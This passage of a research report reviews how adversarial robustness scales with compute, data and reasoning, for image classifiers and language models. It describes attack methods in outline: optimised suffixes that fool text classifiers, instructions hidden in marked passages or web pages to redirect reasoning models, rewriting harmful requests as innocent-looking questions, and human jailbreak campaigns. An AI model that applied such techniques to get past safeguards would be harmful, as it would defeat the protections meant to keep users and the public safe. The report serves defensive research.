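E is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another. With 10²⁵ operations, up to ten thousand times as many as the record network needed, the two versions predict losses of 0.53 and 0.56. Almost all of that loss is E, which more computing cannot remove. The predicted limit on accuracy is about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would take 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 some 3,000 years.

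Better use of the same computation still improved robustness. The previous record was 70.7%, from a network with 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues used their formula to choose the balance of network size and data, and reached 71.6% with 79 million weights and the same amount of computation. They then used more computation to reach 73.7%.

The forecast extrapolates the results to as much as a billion times more compute, and it covers only one type of network on one image dataset. A new network design could have a lower E. The human benchmark is even weaker, because the three people who judged the images were all members of the research team and saw only the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. The estimate assumes that people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly.

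Using GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team concluded that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. Without those pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people score about 96.5%, so the gap between them hardly changes.

Scaling up has improved robustness more on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 project called AdvXL, which adversarially trained a model with about a billion weights on some five billion examples. The model reached 71% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work. A plateau on small images therefore does not prove that more effort has stopped improving robustness everywhere.

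### Larger language models

In 2023 FAR.AI called for plots of robustness against model size, and its researchers later produced them for language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested the Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most tasks the model sorted text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The attacks added a short string to the end of the text and searched for the wording most likely to cause a mistake.

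Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked far better. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly attacked texts to the training pool. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round used more.

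Howe and colleagues then measured how much computing an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. For each model, the relation was roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. More training therefore brings diminishing returns for a model of fixed size. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it.

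The two sides also spend compute differently, since the defender trains once while this attacker had to search again for every text. In one experiment on spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the compute of the model's original training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. That adversarial training took ten times as much compute as attacking a single text, so over thousands of texts the defender would use far less than the attacker. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because the attacker also has to search only once.

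The protection was partly specific to the attack used in training. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept much less. When the string came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

Evidence from chatbots is more limited. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that among seven open models, larger ones tended to resist jailbreaks better, but with so few models a trend that strong would appear by chance about one time in eight. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and 18% of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion. These two models are nearly the same size, so something else, probably safety training, must explain most of the difference. Zaremba and colleagues cite an analysis with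 the opposite trend, in which models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak tests.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computing power while a model is answering. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on a problem, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring a marked passage controlled by an attacker, who might want it to answer 42 whatever the sum. Longer passages and more attempts helped the attacker, but the success rate of an attack of any given strength usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Tests with instructions hidden in web pages gave similar results. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures.

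More reasoning did little against requests for harmful help. An attack program rewrote the requests as innocent-looking questions on the same subjects, and within a few attempts it usually got an answer that the automated judge counted as harmful, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the judge and the model's own rules, because many of the answers were acceptable replies to the rewritten questions. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it cannot resolve ambiguity about what the rules forbid.

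Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with the three middle levels all close to 16. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so chance could easily shift it by a fifth. The doubling from lowest to highest is probably real, but it is small compared with the fortyfold difference AISI measured between two generations of safeguards.

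In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) obtained similar benefits with smaller open models. They also found that more reasoning makes models less robust if outsiders can see the intermediate steps, presumably because a longer text has more places where forbidden material can appear.

According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training. If so, robustness training and extra reasoning reinforce each other, and experiments that vary only one of them understate what a developer could gain by increasing both.

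### Theoretical limits

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves that learning to resist attacks can take many more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. The proof assumes two normally distributed classes, each spread equally in every direction around its centre, and an attacker who can change every number in an input by up to ε.

A simple learner shows where the extra cost comes from. Suppose that every number in an input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The learner estimates the difference between the classes by averaging n labelled examples, which leaves an error of about σ/√n in each number. On ordinary inputs these errors largely cancel out, so a single example can be enough. An attacker stops them from cancelling by pushing every number in whichever direction does harm. When the noise is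 large, the learner can withstand this only if n is greater than about

$$\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

With d numbers per input, a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy if the noise level σ is below roughly the fourth root of d. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the square root of d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The theorem shows that no other learning method can do much better under these assumptions. In tests with real networks, reaching any given accuracy also took significantly more training pictures when an attacker had altered the test set.

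*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that extra data can raise an adversarially trained model's accuracy, lower it, or do both in turn as the training set grows. That result concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it does not contradict the theorem. Results on CIFAR-10 broadly support the theorem, because most of the large gains since 2017 came with more training images. Those images did not need human labels and did not even have to be photographs, so the extra data was easier to obtain than researchers had reason to expect in 2018.

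Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. In their example, each input contains one strong clue that matches the correct label, say, 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it. Each input also contains many weak clues, which are nearly useless individually but almost always right when combined. The attacker can reverse all the weak clues with small changes.

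After the attack, a typical input from one class looks like a rare ordinary input from the other class, one whose strong clue is wrong. A classifier that is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs must rely on the weak clues in those rare cases, so it mislabels the attacked input. If it gets 99% of ordinary inputs right, it can get at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right with or without the attack. In this example, a robust system is possible, but it gives up about five points of accuracy, which is a real loss.

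The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the assumption that the best predictions need clues an attacker can reverse without changing the correct label. People are both accurate and hard to fool with small changes, which suggests that photographs contain enough other clues. Bunzel's data also suggest that the conflict is not absolute. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 5.9 points less accurate on clean pictures than the best undefended network, and a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier is only 4.3 points less accurate. The robust network was slightly more accurate in two of 184 comparisons with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

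Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why progress is slow. They estimated the number of independent directions in which a picture can vary while staying in one class. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, the number was between 10 and about 20. For all the inputs that an undefended network confidently calls cats, including many that look like noise to a person, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Because these inputs extend in nearly every direction, every photograph of a dog is close to one that the network calls a cat.

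Among 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, but even the best were far from the figure for real photographs. It is unclear which causes which, because adversarial training might reduce the number of directions as a side effect. CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of pictures and text, had the same problem. This is some evidence that adding more ordinary training data will not solve it, and that progress depends on finding a different way to train.

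### Many small projects or one concentrated effort

A few companies have raised the work needed to jailbreak their best-protected products from minutes to hours or days. The leading companies employ perhaps several dozen to several hundred people on robustness. Three hundred people working for three years would put in 900 person-years, about an eighth of the lowest estimate for the published literature. The companies have probably achieved more per person than published research has, judged by how well products in use are protected.

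Unlike a university group, a company can retrain its model, put filters around it, watch for suspicious accounts and repair a flaw once it knows about it. Only OpenAI could have run the early experiments on o1's private reasoning, and Wu and colleagues relied on open models to repeat them outside OpenAI. Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion weights because they lacked the computing power for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 72 billion.

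Concentrated effort has also worked outside the companies. Bartoldson and three colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, set the CIFAR-10 record after hundreds of training runs, which together used more than 10²² operations. They had no product to control, so their success suggests that computing power and a single focus help even without that control. They also relied on a training method and image generators that others had published.

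The same is true of the companies, which makes the per-person comparison misleading. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1 with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers, and several of their other attacks also came from published work. Adversarial training and the practice of designing an attack for each defence also came from the open literature. Dividing a company's results by its staff credits them with work that thousands of others did. It also ignores how much more money and computing power each employee has, so the advantage per dollar may be much smaller or may not exist.

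The companies' task was easier as well. A company can hide its filters and ban people who keep probing them, which the designer of an image defence cannot do. In the companies' strictest tests, an attack succeeds only if it gets detailed help with serious harm. Image defences would look better too if their designers could keep the network secret and cut off an attacker after fifty attempts. Nobody has tested both kinds of defence under the same rules, and hours of expert work cannot be converted into points of robust accuracy.

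Comparing companies avoids some of these problems, because they all control their own models. Their protection still varies enormously, and AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences. This is the best available evidence that more effort leads to more protection, although the companies also differ in skill, computing power and willingness to refuse customers. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard would allow a better test. If the companies with weak safeguards adopted the defences on its list and their models became much harder to break, effort would be the most likely explanation for the current differences.
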